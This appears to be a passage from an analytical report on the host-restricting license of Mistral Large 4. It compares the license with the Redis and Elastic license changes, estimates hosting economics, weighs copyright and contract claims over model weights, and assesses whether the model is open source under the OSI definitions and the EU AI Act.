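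Valkey had a more experienced team. Its founders forked Redis 7.2.4 and launched the project at the Linux Foundation eight days after Redis announced its license change. *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) found that 52 people at 13 companies contributed regularly in Valkey's first year, and that 22 of them had previously worked on Redis. Redis lost all its regular outside contributors within six months of the license change.

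Foster counted 31 regular contributors to OpenTofu at 11 companies in its first year, none of whom had contributed to Terraform before. Employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote more than half of the added code. OpenTofu shows that programmers can take over a large program they did not write if they have its source code and employers willing to pay them.

Redict, another fork of Redis, closed in November 2026 after failing to build a lasting community, partly because of Valkey's success, according to Linuxiac's *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (2026).

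### Revenue and the return to open licenses

The license changes had no clear effect on the companies' revenue. *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024), by the analyst firm RedMonk, examined MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, a data-streaming company that had also changed its terms. It found that revenue kept growing at about the same rate after the changes as before. MongoDB's market value rose greatly after its change, while HashiCorp's fell.

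This evidence is thin because the study covered only four companies, and Confluent had no public accounts from before its license change. RedMonk also acknowledged that nobody can know how the companies would have done under their old licenses. If competition from cloud providers would otherwise have slowed their growth, steady growth could mean the new licenses worked.

Elastic and Redis both judged their license changes successful when they partly reversed them. In August 2024 Elastic said it would add the AGPL as an option for Elasticsearch, alongside the Elastic License and the SSPL. Elastic wrote that it had expected a fork and that the earlier change, though painful, had "worked", because Amazon was now committed to OpenSearch and customers were less confused about which product belonged to which company.

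Redis added the AGPL on 1 May 2025, starting with version 8. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, its chief executive, Trollope (2025), likewise wrote that the 2024 change had achieved its goal, since AWS and Google now maintained their own fork, but had hurt relations with the Redis community. Redis's original author, antirez, who had rejoined the company in late 2024, welcomed the return to open source.

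By these accounts, the companies succeeded in getting Amazon to stop selling a service based on their new code, not in getting it to pay for the code. The AGPL again lets any host sell access to the current versions without paying a fee, as long as it publishes its changes to the program itself. By the time Elastic and Redis offered the AGPL, their largest competitors were maintaining forks and had less reason to return.

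Some users have not returned to Redis either. In November 2026, eighteen months after Redis restored an open-source option, the US government's Cloud.gov platform announced it was replacing Redis with Valkey. According to Linuxiac's *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey* (2026), existing users have to move by 15 January 2027.

### How well the comparison fits Large 4

A host that cannot get a license for Large 4 has no open version to fork. Mistral's closest substitute is the Apache-licensed Large 3, but improving it to match Large 4 would be a different kind of work from maintaining a database.

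Valkey's developers had the same source code Redis's developers used. They could fix one fault or speed up one command at a time, and each change improved the program for everyone. A host with the Large 3 weights has the trained model but not its training data. To match Large 4, it would need its own data, researchers who can train very large models, and far more computing power than it needs to serve customers. A group like OpenTofu's 31 regular contributors could not supply these through programming alone.

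The forks also helped companies that could not have created them. Amazon paid for most of the early work on OpenSearch, and the Apache license let any small host offer it without paying a license fee. A large cloud company that trained a rival to Large 4, however, would not have to publish the weights.

Model hosts, however, have less need for an exact replacement than database hosts do. A company's programs may depend on a database's commands and the way it stores data, which is why AWS promised customers that OpenSearch would remain compatible with their existing software. Replacing a language model can mean rewriting instructions and repeating tests, but much of the surrounding software can stay the same. A host could therefore switch to a rival such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as Redis users switched to Valkey, if the rival's license allows hosting.

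The users' complaint about changed terms is also weaker in Mistral's case. Mistral published the Large 4 license together with the weights, so nobody had built a service on those weights under freer terms. Hosts of Large 3 can still complain that Mistral departed from its 2025 commitment to Apache 2.0, since they may have planned for a successor under the same license.

Mistral has a better claim to payment than Redis had, because unpaid outside programmers wrote much of Redis but little of Mistral's model. Mistral may also have more bargaining power with large cloud companies. Amazon could respond to Elastic's license by having its own programmers develop a copy of the last open version, but it cannot get Large 4 that way.

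## Effects on hosting companies and their customers

A host that wants to sell Mistral Large 4 has to negotiate with Mistral. Few companies were selling the model at release. KIberblick found it on Mistral's own API, OpenRouter, an Nvidia endpoint and Microsoft Foundry, the part of Microsoft's cloud that sells access to AI models.

### Who sells access to Large 4

During the preview, only Mistral sold access to the model. *Mistral Large 4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price-tracking page by MapleHill Labs, listed no other provider on 7 October. On the day Mistral published the weights, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was the first cloud provider to offer the new version. Microsoft runs the model in Sweden for customers who want their data to stay in the EU.

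Microsoft almost certainly has an agreement with Mistral, since its announcement describes the two companies as working together to expand access to Mistral's models, but the terms do not appear to be public. Nvidia also has close ties to Mistral, which belongs to Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition for developing open models, but neither company appears to have published an agreement about the Large 4 endpoint. OpenRouter needs no license of its own because it is a router.

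Other companies can also rely on Microsoft's license. Microsoft's announcement names one early customer, Blackbox AI, which sells businesses a coding platform and access to AI models. By sending its requests to Microsoft, Blackbox can offer Large 4 without its own license.

Mistral has made one part of these arrangements public, the *Partner-served deployment terms*, which apply to customers who use its products through a cloud provider or a reseller. By using a product this way, the customer enters into an agreement with Mistral as well as with the seller. A bank that buys Mistral's products from a cloud company may therefore have obligations to Mistral that it would not have if it bought access to an Apache-licensed model from an independent host. Mistral states in the terms that it has no access to the customer's data or to the machines.

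The table compares the number of sellers with those for other models.

| Model | Sellers listed | When | Does a host need permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mistral Large" (older versions) | 8 | April 2026 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4 | May 2026 | No |
| Kimi K3 | 7, through OpenRouter alone | July 2026 | Only above a revenue threshold |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4 | October 2026 | Yes |

The first two counts come from two entries in LLMReference's catalogue of models, *Mistral Large* and *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct*. The counts are not fully comparable. The figures for the older Mistral Large and for Large 4 both include OpenRouter, which runs neither model, and all three Mistral figures include Mistral itself. Even so, they are no evidence that a permissive license attracts more hosts. The older Mistral Large had twice as many sellers as Large 3, although every host needed Mistral's agreement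 to offer it. But it had also been available for longer, and Mistral had built a network of partners for it. In 2024, Mistral directed customers to Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Snowflake, IBM and the French cloud company Outscale.

A permissive license has more effect on which companies can become hosts. Most sellers of the older model were large American firms with enough staff and sales to negotiate with Mistral.

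### What a host could charge

Mistral has an interest in controlling who sells Large 4 because it sells access itself, at $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. Repeated input, which takes less work to process, costs $0.07 per million tokens. KIberblick gives the list price at the start of the preview as $1.36 for input and $4.18 for output. But MapleHill Labs showed exactly half that on 7 October, $0.68 and $2.09, so early users may have had a discount, and their price may have changed little at release.

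Microsoft charges the same as Mistral for its standard service and 10 percent more for processing that stays in the United States. The matching price does not show that Mistral dictates what Microsoft charges, because Microsoft also matched Mistral's prices for Large 3, which it could have sold at any price. A licensed host may be able to charge less than Mistral. LLMReference listed the older Mistral Large at $2 for input and $6 for output from Mistral, $0.90 each from the host Fireworks, and $10 each from IBM, though some of these differences may reflect different versions of the model.

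A host has no training costs to recover, so in principle it can undercut the developer. Its cost per million tokens is the hourly cost of its servers divided by the millions of tokens they produce in an hour. Two published figures allow a rough estimate of the revenue available to cover that cost. KIberblick reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, measured Large 4's speed at 161 tokens per second. Hugging Face's example configuration handles 16 requests at a time on eight GPUs. If all 16 ran at that speed without a pause, the server would produce about 9.3 million tokens an hour. At Mistral's output price, those tokens would bring in $19.50 an hour, or about $2.40 per GPU.

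Charges for input would add to this. Three tokens of new input for every token of output would double it to about $4.90 per GPU, though much of the input in long conversations is repeated and earns only a tenth of the price. A host could also handle more than 16 requests at once, though each would run more slowly, but no server is busy all the time. The calculation combines a speed from one setup with a limit from another, so it shows only the scale of the problem. A host that pays several dollars an hour for each GPU needs a lot of steady traffic to match Mistral's price, and even more to beat it.

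Evidence from Large 3 supports this. Spheron's *Mistral API Pricing vs Self-Hosted LLMs*, a blog post from a company that rents out GPUs, concludes that running Large 3 on rented machines usually costs more per token than buying it from Mistral. Spheron would benefit from the opposite conclusion, which makes this one more credible. However, the post concerns businesses that run the model for themselves, and a host with many customers can keep its machines busier, which lowers its cost per token. The cheapest seller of Large 3 on LLMReference's list was Amazon, at $0.80 for a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, the same as Mistral's standard price. No host on the list had undercut Mistral, although any of them could have done so without asking.

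Small hosts may therefore be less of a threat to Mistral than its license suggests. A very large cloud company is a more serious threat, because it has cheap hardware and existing customers, and can afford to sell a popular model at a low margin. Mistral could match its price because it has already paid for training. But if competition pushed the price down to the cost of running the model, neither company would earn anything toward training the next model. The service-provider condition, which Maier calls "a reasonable business choice", allows Mistral to ask for a share of the hosts' income. At the 30 percent that Moonshot reportedly sought for Kimi K3, Mistral would receive $0.63 of every $2.10 and the host would keep $1.47.

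Mistral also hosts other developers' models. In August 2026, Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* announced that its platform would offer GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on the same terms of service as its own models. Mistral has since added DeepSeek. If those models have permissive licenses, as some of Z.ai's earlier ones did, Mistral can sell access to them without the kind of agreement it requires from hosts of Large 4.

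### Customers who need a host

Mistral's main argument for open weights is that nobody can cut off access to them once they are public. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, makes this argument in *1 050 milliards de paramètres entraînés en Europe* (2026), an article from the French technology site Goodtech. The article contrasts open weights with American models such as Anthropic's, which the US government has shown it can restrict.

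Stock is right about organizations that have a copy and the machines to run it. They can keep using the model even if Mistral goes out of business or falls out with their government. They can also keep the same version for as long as they like. This matters because, as Ortiz explains, each version behaves slightly differently, and a forced change can break systems built around the old one. According to Mistral's August announcement, most of its customers already run its models in their own data centers or cloud environments. But Large 4 is much bigger than most of those models, and Ortiz notes that even some universities may find it impractical to run.

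A customer who can't run the model has much weaker protection if its host loses the right to offer it. If a group of hospitals buys access to Large 4 from Microsoft and Microsoft's agreement with Mistral ends, another host cannot take over the service without Mistral's permission, even though the weights are still on Hugging Face. The hospitals can move to Mistral's API, find another licensed host, or rent enough GPUs and hire people to run the model. With Large 3, any host with suitable machines could take over the next day. The hospitals would do well to ask any host of Large 4 how long its agreement lasts and how much notice they would get if it ended.

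A European customer that wants to avoid American suppliers has even fewer choices. Mistral was the only non-American company among the four sellers at release. Microsoft's machines in Sweden keep data in Europe, but Microsoft remains subject to American law. Its announcement fairly describes sovereignty as "a continuum of control" rather than a matter of location alone, but a customer worried about American export controls would still be depending on an American company. That customer can only run the model itself or buy from Mistral, unless Mistral licenses another European host.

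The most likely hosts for Large 4 already sell Mistral's other models. Journal du Net's *OVH, Scaleway, Mistral... Comparatif des inférenceurs souverains d'IA* (2026), dated 20 November, compares Mistral, OVHcloud, Scaleway and Cloud Temple, four French companies that sell access to models by API. All four offer Mistral's open-weight models, but only Mistral offers its proprietary ones. The comparison treats the open-weight models as one group, so it does not show whether the other three companies offer Large 4. No host appears to have commented publicly on the license or announced that it had agreed terms.

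A refusal would not affect the three companies equally. Scaleway has the widest range, including DeepSeek and GLM, whose latest models score higher than Large 4 on the general index that KIberblick cites. OVHcloud and Cloud Temple offer neither, though both have Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's open-weight models. Journal du Net reports that many IT directors prefer GLM and Qwen for their versatility and value for money. A French host without Large 4 would still have models in demand, but it could lose customers who insist on a European one.

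OVHcloud might have particular difficulty getting a license. In June 2026 its chief executive, Octave Klaba, said at a Paris technology conference that Europe needed more models of its own. OVHcloud plans to develop advanced models, which could make it a direct competitor of Mistral, according to StartupCafe's *Un furnizor francez de servicii cloud vrea să dezvolte modele AI* (2026), a Romanian article based on a Reuters report. Mistral would then have to decide whether to license its flagship model to a rival, and competition law probably wouldn't force it to. European law can require a dominant company to supply competitors in exceptional cases, but Mistral is far from dominant because several Chinese developers offer stronger open-weight models.

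Mistral also has reasons to license hosting companies. Each licensed host brings customers Mistral might not reach alone, and probably pays a fee. In its August announcement, Mistral promised that its models would remain available through partners.

A cloud company without a license can still rent out GPUs for customers to run Large 4 on. OVHcloud's *Reference Architecture* describes this arrangement for an earlier model with 123 billion parameters. The customer obtained license information from Mistral, downloaded the weights to storage at OVHcloud, and ran the model on GPUs that OVHcloud billed by the minute. With Large 4, most customers could skip the first step, because the public license already gives them permission. They would need newer hardware than the H100 and older GPUs listed in the guide. They would also have to operate the model themselves, which many customers pay a host to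 do for them.

In July 2026, three months before the release, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warned businesses that providers of closed models gain leverage over their customers. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, commented that "the pitch ends at Mistral's door", which applies quite well to hosted access to Large 4. On the day of the release, Mensch told Dotson that open source was essential to keep AI from ending up "in the hands of a few actors", but the service-provider condition lets Mistral decide which companies may sell its best model. Mistral's leverage is limited, though, because customers who dislike the terms can switch to another model, and can test Large 4 on rented machines before committing to anyone.

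### Copyright and database rights in the weights

If a host sold access to Large 4 without permission, Mistral would first have to show that the host had infringed a right it held. This is easy for ordinary software, because copyright protects the code that programmers write. It is uncertain whether copyright covers a model's weights, which nobody writes.

In the EU, copyright protects a work only if it is the author's own intellectual creation, reflecting free and creative choices. Mistral's engineers chose the data, the network's design and the training rewards, but an automatic process calculated the model's trillion numbers. Mistral could compare its engineers to a photographer, who arranges the scene and the light while the camera records the picture. A host could answer that a photographer has a particular picture in mind, while Mistral's engineers wanted a model that worked well and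 did not care which numbers achieved it.

Mistral could also argue that the weights are part of a computer program, which EU law protects separately. But a program consists of instructions, and weights are closer to data that a program reads. In 2024, in a dispute between Sony and Datel, a maker of cheating software for video games, the EU's Court of Justice decided that software copyright does not cover the values a program places in memory while it runs, as long as they can't be used to reproduce the program. That decision makes Mistral's argument harder, although weights differ from those values because they are fixed in advance and determine nearly everything the model does.

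American law presents a similar problem. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that a copyrighted work must have a human author. The case concerned a picture whose creator named a machine as its only author, so it does not rule out copyright in weights that people worked hard to produce. But Mistral would have to identify the human expression in the weights, because effort alone is not enough.

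The files published with the weights, such as documentation and settings, are easier to protect because people wrote some of them. But a host could replace most of these files with its own versions and run the model with open-source software.

The EU also has a database right, which protects collections even if they are not creative. It lasts 15 years and prevents others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of a database whose maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting its contents. Mistral is a European company and invested a great deal, so the right looks promising at first. There are two difficulties:

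- A database has to be a collection of independent items that people can access individually. A single weight means nothing without the others.
- The investment has to go into collecting existing material. In 2004, in a case about horse-racing data, the Court of Justice decided that money spent on creating the data does not count. Training creates the weights.

Mistral may well have a database right in the collection of text and images it used for training. But Mistral has not published it, and a host that copies the weights does not obviously copy a substantial part of the collection.

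Trade-secret law cannot help Mistral once the weights are public. French law also allows a claim for "parasitism" against a business that unfairly profits from another's investment. In 2024 France's highest civil court explained that the claimant must identify a specific economic value and show that the defendant meant to benefit from it. Mistral could point to an expensive model and a host that sold it under Mistral's name. The host would reply that Mistral had given the model to everyone else for free. The claim does not depend on copyright, but it would be of little use against a host with no connection to France.

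If Mistral has copyright in the weights, its position is strong, because a host that ignored the condition would be copying the work without permission. French courts have enforced open-source licenses on this basis. In 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay more than €500,000 for breaking the license on a small firm's software. The case took more than a decade, and copyright in the software was much less doubtful than copyright in model weights.

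### The license as a contract

Mistral could instead argue that the host agreed to the license and then breached it. A contract can restrict the use of material that no copyright or database right protects. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2015, when the airline Ryanair objected to a travel website that took flight data from Ryanair's site. Visitors to Ryanair's site had to tick a box to accept its terms.

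Mistral would also have to prove that the host had agreed to the license. Its older Research License addressed this by stating that anyone who used or even accessed the model agreed to be bound, and that the terms applied "regardless of the source" of the copy. The accounts of the Large 4 license report no such clause, and the standard MIT text has none. The MIT text reads as a permission that people may use, rather than an agreement they sign. If no underlying right made that permission necessary, a host could say that it had declined the offer and used files that were free to all.

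A court might not accept a professional host's claim that it never agreed to the license. The license is on the page where people download the weights, and a company in this business can hardly claim that it never saw it. In many countries, a court can infer agreement from conduct when someone knows the terms and takes the benefit. The argument that the host agreed would be much stronger if it had clicked a button to accept the terms, or had written to Mistral to ask for a license and then gone ahead without one.

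The difference between copyright and contract matters when a host gets the weights from someone other than Mistral. Unsloth distributes its compressed version with Mistral's license label, so a host that downloads it gets the same warning as one that goes to Mistral directly. But someone could pass on the files without the label. If copyright protects the weights, the host still needs Mistral's permission, which nobody else can give. Not knowing about the license might reduce the damages but would not allow the host to continue using the weights. If Mistral has only a contract, it can sue the person who removed the label, but a host that never saw the terms probably hasn't agreed to them.

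### Identifying an unlicensed host

Mistral would usually not need technical evidence to find unlicensed hosts, because hosts advertise what they sell. It can search price trackers and compare the sellers with its list of licensed hosts. MapleHill Labs' *Pixtral Large 2502 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), which also lists prices for related models, still showed Large 4 at $0.70 and $2.10 on 20 November. An unlicensed host offering a large discount would be easy to notice.

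A host could hide the model by selling it under another name, perhaps as its own invention. Mistral would then have to test the service from outside. Three methods could help:

- **Token counts.** Most APIs report how many tokens a request used. Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, so a set of unusual words can produce a recognizable pattern of counts. Models from the same developer may share a pattern, so this might identify Mistral without identifying Large 4.
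- **Next-token choices.** Mistral can send the same prompts to the suspected service and to its own copy, and compare which tokens they choose. Compression would not hide the match very well, since even Unsloth's smallest version usually makes the same first choice as the original.
- **Probabilities.** Some APIs also show how likely the model considered each alternative. Agreement across thousands of these numbers is stronger evidence than similar text, because unrelated models often write similar sentences.

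Further training would weaken all of these signs except the token counts. Mistral could also accuse the wrong company, because a model trained on Large 4's answers, which the license appears to allow, could sound very much like Large 4 without containing any of its weights. Mistral would probably need to inspect the host's machines to be certain. In France, a copyright owner can ask a judge to send a bailiff to collect evidence without warning from a suspected infringer, but Mistral would have to persuade the judge that it had a plausible right in the weights.

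The legal uncertainty matters less for large hosts than for small ones. Microsoft or Amazon would gain little from testing the law, because they want early access to Mistral's next models and their business customers expect them to have permission for what they sell. A small host with no relationship with Mistral has less to lose, especially outside Europe. Its customers would probably not be infringing themselves, but they could lose service without notice if Mistral won an injunction.

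## Whether Mistral Large 4 counts as open

People disagree about whether to call Mistral Large 4 "open", because hosts need permission to sell access to it. The model fits the usual meaning of "open-weight" but meets neither of the Open Source Initiative's definitions. The question also has legal consequences in the EU, where the AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of its duties.

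### The Open Source Definition

*The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains the ten criteria by which the Open Source Initiative judges software licenses. A license must not discriminate against any person or group (criterion 5) or stop anyone from using the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research (criterion 6). Everyone who receives a copy must also get the same rights without needing an additional license (criterion 7).

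The Large 4 license breaks all three rules. It gives one group, companies with a model-as-a-service business and their affiliates, fewer rights than everyone else. It restricts a field of endeavor, selling access to models, and the agreement that Mistral requires from hosts is an additional license.

A host that applies to Mistral gets its rights from Mistral's decision rather than from the public license, and Mistral can apparently refuse. Mistral could argue that it excludes nobody because any host can apply, but being able to apply is not the same as having the rights. According to the annotations, the rule on fields of endeavor is meant to prevent "license traps that prevent open source from being used commercially". A license that makes one kind of business negotiate before any commercial use is a clear example of such a trap.

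Mistral Large 4 does not count as open on either reading of the service-provider condition. The license still restricts a field of endeavor on Maier's narrower reading, and the discrimination is more obvious on KIberblick's wider one.

The definition does not allow even small restrictions. A license that barred a single company would fail, and Kimi K3's license fails even though it exempts small hosts. The Open Source Initiative would not approve even MongoDB's Server Side Public License, which lets hosts operate without permission if they publish their code.

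Criterion 2 is harder to apply to a model. It requires the source code, in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. People usually change a model by training its weights further, which suggests that the weights are the equivalent of source code. But the weights reveal little about how the developer produced them, and someone removing a flaw that came from the training data may need to know what the data contained. The Open Source Initiative addressed this problem in a separate definition for AI.

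### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition 1.0, from October 2024, requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, change and share it. To make this possible, the developer must provide the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information".

Data information is a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer has to explain where all the data came from and how it selected, labeled and filtered that data. It must also list the data that is public or that others can get from third parties, even for a fee. It does not have to publish the data. For example, a developer that trained on a newspaper's paid archive could keep its copy private but would have to say where others could buy access.

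The same requirements apply to weights on their own, so a developer cannot avoid them by claiming only that its weights are open source.

Large 4 fails the test regardless of its data, because hosts have to ask permission. Large 3 passes that part, since Apache 2.0 lets anyone use it for any purpose, but it falls short on the rest. Besides the missing information about its data, the European Open Source AI Index found no training code, research paper or data sheet for Large 3. The index has at least one error, a link to the Large 3 model card that leads to a MiniMax model, but its main finding matches Mistral's stated policy. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes a Mistral help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." On that page, Mistral also says it keeps the "training logic" of its models proprietary.

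| Requirement | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Use for any purpose without asking | Met | Not met |
| Published weights | Met | Met |
| Full description of the training data | Not met | No sign of one |
| Complete training code | Not met | No sign of it |

Stanford's researchers scored a different model, Mistral Medium 3, but the help page describes a general practice. At the preview, Mistral disclosed only that the Large 4 data covered more than 160 languages and that a significant share of it was multilingual. The company promised more details on the model's architecture and the later stages of training, and KIberblick expects a full technical report. Such a report could be useful to researchers and still omit most of what the definition requires.

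Even if Mistral dropped the service-provider condition, Large 4 would still not be open source AI in this sense. Like Large 3, it would have a permissive license but largely undisclosed training.

### What people call the model

The label "open-weight" requires much less. Goodtech uses it to mean only that people can get all the trained weights and run, modify and examine the model themselves. Large 4 clearly qualifies, but so did Mistral Large 2 under its much stricter Research License.

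The release announcement is titled "Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight", and its summary calls the model "fully open-weight". "Fully" adds little, because a model's weights are either available or not. Mistral also restricts a version with reduced moderation to vetted partners.

Mistral has not kept strictly to the narrower term, "open weights". The announcement's web address ends in "oss", the usual abbreviation for open-source software. This is weak evidence of how the company wants people to see the model, since few readers look at an address. The preview announcement is stronger evidence. Mistral called Large 4 competitive with "the strongest open-source models globally" there, which could lead a reader to think that Large 4 is one of them. Mensch also spoke of "open source" rather than open weights when he explained the release to Dotson.

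The press has called Mistral Large 4 both "open-source" and "open weights", sometimes in the same publication. The technology news site SiliconANGLE published Deutscher's (2026) *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* on 6 October, when Mistral had published neither the weights nor a license. Three weeks later, Dotson's headline on the same site correctly said "open weights".

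Goodtech wrote that open weight does not mean open source, and that either an unpublished training dataset or a restriction on commercial use, such as the license's condition on hosts, can disqualify a model. Its standard for data is slightly too strict, because the Open Source AI Definition requires a full description of the data rather than the data itself. Maier concluded that the model has open weights but is not open source in the strict sense.

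### How strictly to use the word

The best argument for using "open source" strictly is that the term lets people know what they may do before they read a license. A programmer who sees it knows that they can use the program for any purpose without paying a fee or asking permission. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* aims to give everyone the same ability to build on a system as its original developers have, without further permissions. Large 4 does not offer this, because a company that improves the model cannot sell access to it as Mistral can.

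Using the term "open" strictly also spares businesses from checking for many small exceptions. If Mistral could exclude hosts and still call its model open, the maker of a free accounting program could exclude other accounting companies, and the maker of a mapping tool could exclude delivery firms. Each rule would affect few people, but a business that combines hundreds of components would have to check every license against everything it does, and again whenever it started a new line of business.

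Counting only the companies that need permission also underestimates the condition's effect. Most potential users of Large 4 need another company to host it, so the condition limits their choice of provider even though it doesn't mention them.

Some critics regard loose use of "open" as misleading advertising. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* argues that many companies' "open" AI projects amount to "openwashing", or claiming the reputation of open source without granting its freedoms. It names Mistral as a company that began with a commitment to openness and then became more closed. That criticism would have seemed less fair in December 2025, when Mistral released its flagship under Apache 2.0. The Large 4 license gives the criticism new support, though Mistral mostly uses the accurate term for this model.

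On the other side, the condition leaves the model open for nearly everyone who might want to run it. Banks and carmakers with no hosting business in their corporate group can do almost everything with Large 4 that they can do with Large 3. Calling the model "not open" because of a condition that will never affect them would mislead them about their rights.

A strict yes-or-no test also hides differences that matter to users. Large 3, Large 4 and a model that nobody outside its developer can download all fail the Open Source AI Definition, yet a host may sell access to the first, must ask about the second and cannot obtain the third. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, made a similar complaint in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*. He called the Open Source Initiative's approach "one size fits all" and wanted the organization to define a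 spectrum instead.

Some projects already treat Large 4 as open. Maier reports that Open Math OS, a workspace for mathematicians, uses only open models so that its community can inspect and run them and keep control of its data. It offers Large 4 alongside Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A restriction on commercial hosting makes little difference to a community that wants models for these reasons.

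Mistral paid for a very expensive training run, and without a license condition that let it charge hosts, it might have kept the weights private, leaving users who can run the model worse off. This is plausible but hard to test, and Mistral had released Large 3 without such a condition less than a year earlier.

These are good arguments for the license, but they do not show that "open source" is the right name for it. Maier finds Mistral's condition reasonable but still wants a different word for the result. "Open-weight" is accurate and does not diminish what Mistral has released, though it needs an addition such as "with a license required for hosts". "Open" alone is the least helpful choice, since a bank and a hosting company would understand it differently.

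### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Mistral's duties for Large 4 began on 6 October, when it first made the model available in the EU through an API. API access counts even if the developer has not released the weights.

Article 53(2) relieves developers of some documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source license and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. Article 54(6) similarly exempts developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Neither exemption applies to a model with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models.

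| Duty | Does the open-source exemption remove it? | Would Mistral otherwise have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | Yes | No, because it is a French company |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | No | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | No | Yes |

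The Act does not define a free and open-source license in detail, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. They allow conditions about crediting the developer or passing the model on under similar terms, but almost no other limits on use. They list several restrictions that disqualify a license, including "requirements to obtain separate commercial licences for specific use cases". The service-provider condition fits that description closely.

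Mistral could argue that its license differs from the example because, on the wider reading, the condition depends on what kind of business a company runs, not on a specific use. This argument would not help much, because the Commission also expects "anyone" to have free access to the model and the right to use it without restrictions. Restricting a class of companies is, if anything, further from that standard than restricting one activity.

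The Commission also requires that the developer not charge for access, use, modification or distribution. A dual license that is free for academics but charges for commercial use, or for use above a certain scale, is its example of one that fails this requirement. Mistral's arrangement is similar, except that hosts are the ones who pay. Selling access through Mistral's own API would not by itself have broken the rule, since the guidelines allow optional paid services alongside a model that everyone can use freely.

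On these points the Commission's test resembles the Open Source Definition, but it is looser in two ways. A developer can qualify without publishing its training code or a full description of its data. It may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular users. A license with such a ban would fail criterion 6 of the Open Source Definition. Neither difference helps Large 4, because Mistral's condition protects its business rather than the public.

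The Research License would also fail the test because it limits use to research. The Llama 4 and Qwen2.5-72B licenses would fail because they require companies with more than a set number of users to get permission, which is another of the Commission's examples. Large 3's Apache license passes, so Mistral could have claimed the exemption for Large 3 if the model did not pose systemic risk.

The guidelines are not law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, although the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. In court, Mistral could point out that Article 53(2) requires a license that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and that its license allows all four to almost everyone. But the Act's introductory text refers to users who can "freely" do these things, and a host that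 must first reach an agreement cannot do them freely.

EU lawmakers changed parts of the AI Act in 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the changes postponed rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028. Xinhua mentions no change to the open-source exemption or to the rules that identify systemic risk, so both are probably unchanged.

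The duties for general-purpose models were not postponed and became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), two months before Mistral opened the preview. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Estimating the training compute

The documentation duties apply to any model that poses systemic risk, whatever its license. The Act presumes this risk if a model's training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations of AI training. Mistral does not appear to have published a figure for Large 4, but a rough estimate is possible.

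The Commission's guidelines offer two methods. One uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the total number of operations, N is the number of GPUs, L is the training time in seconds, H is the top speed of each GPU in operations per second, and U is the average share of that speed the GPUs achieve.

Mistral has disclosed only N, 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs. A reasonable value for H is 2.5 × 10^15, roughly the chip's rated speed at a common level of precision. The Commission assumes a U of 50 percent in its examples, but this estimate uses 40 percent to be a little more cautious. Deutscher noted that Mistral did not say how long training took, so the time is a guess. Two months, or about 5.2 million seconds, gives 2 × 10^25, twice the threshold. On the same assumptions, the GPUs would reach the threshold after about 30 days.

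The number of GPUs is also slightly uncertain. Deutscher describes 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips, each combining two GPUs with a central processor. If that is correct, Mistral used 7,600 GPUs and the estimate doubles. Mistral's wording, "3,800 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs", supports the lower number.

The Commission's other method, for ordinary models, is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For a mixture of experts like Large 4, the active parameters give a better approximation than the total. Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so it would reach 10^25 operations after about 34 trillion tokens. Mistral has not said how many tokens it used, but a number of that size is realistic, because two much smaller models in the Commission's examples were trained on 36 trillion each.

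| Assumptions | Estimated operations |
|---|---|
| 3,800 GPUs at 40 percent for 60 days | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 3,800 GPUs at 40 percent for 30 days | 0.98 × 10^25 |
| 3,800 GPUs at 20 percent for 60 days | 0.98 × 10^25 |
| 7,600 GPUs at 40 percent for 60 days | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| 49 billion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 0.6 × 10^25 |
| 49 billion active parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 1.06 × 10^25 |

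The two methods agree only roughly. Mistral would have needed about 67 trillion tokens to use 2 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the number in the Commission's examples. The main training run may therefore have been shorter than two months, or less efficient than the first line of the table assumes.

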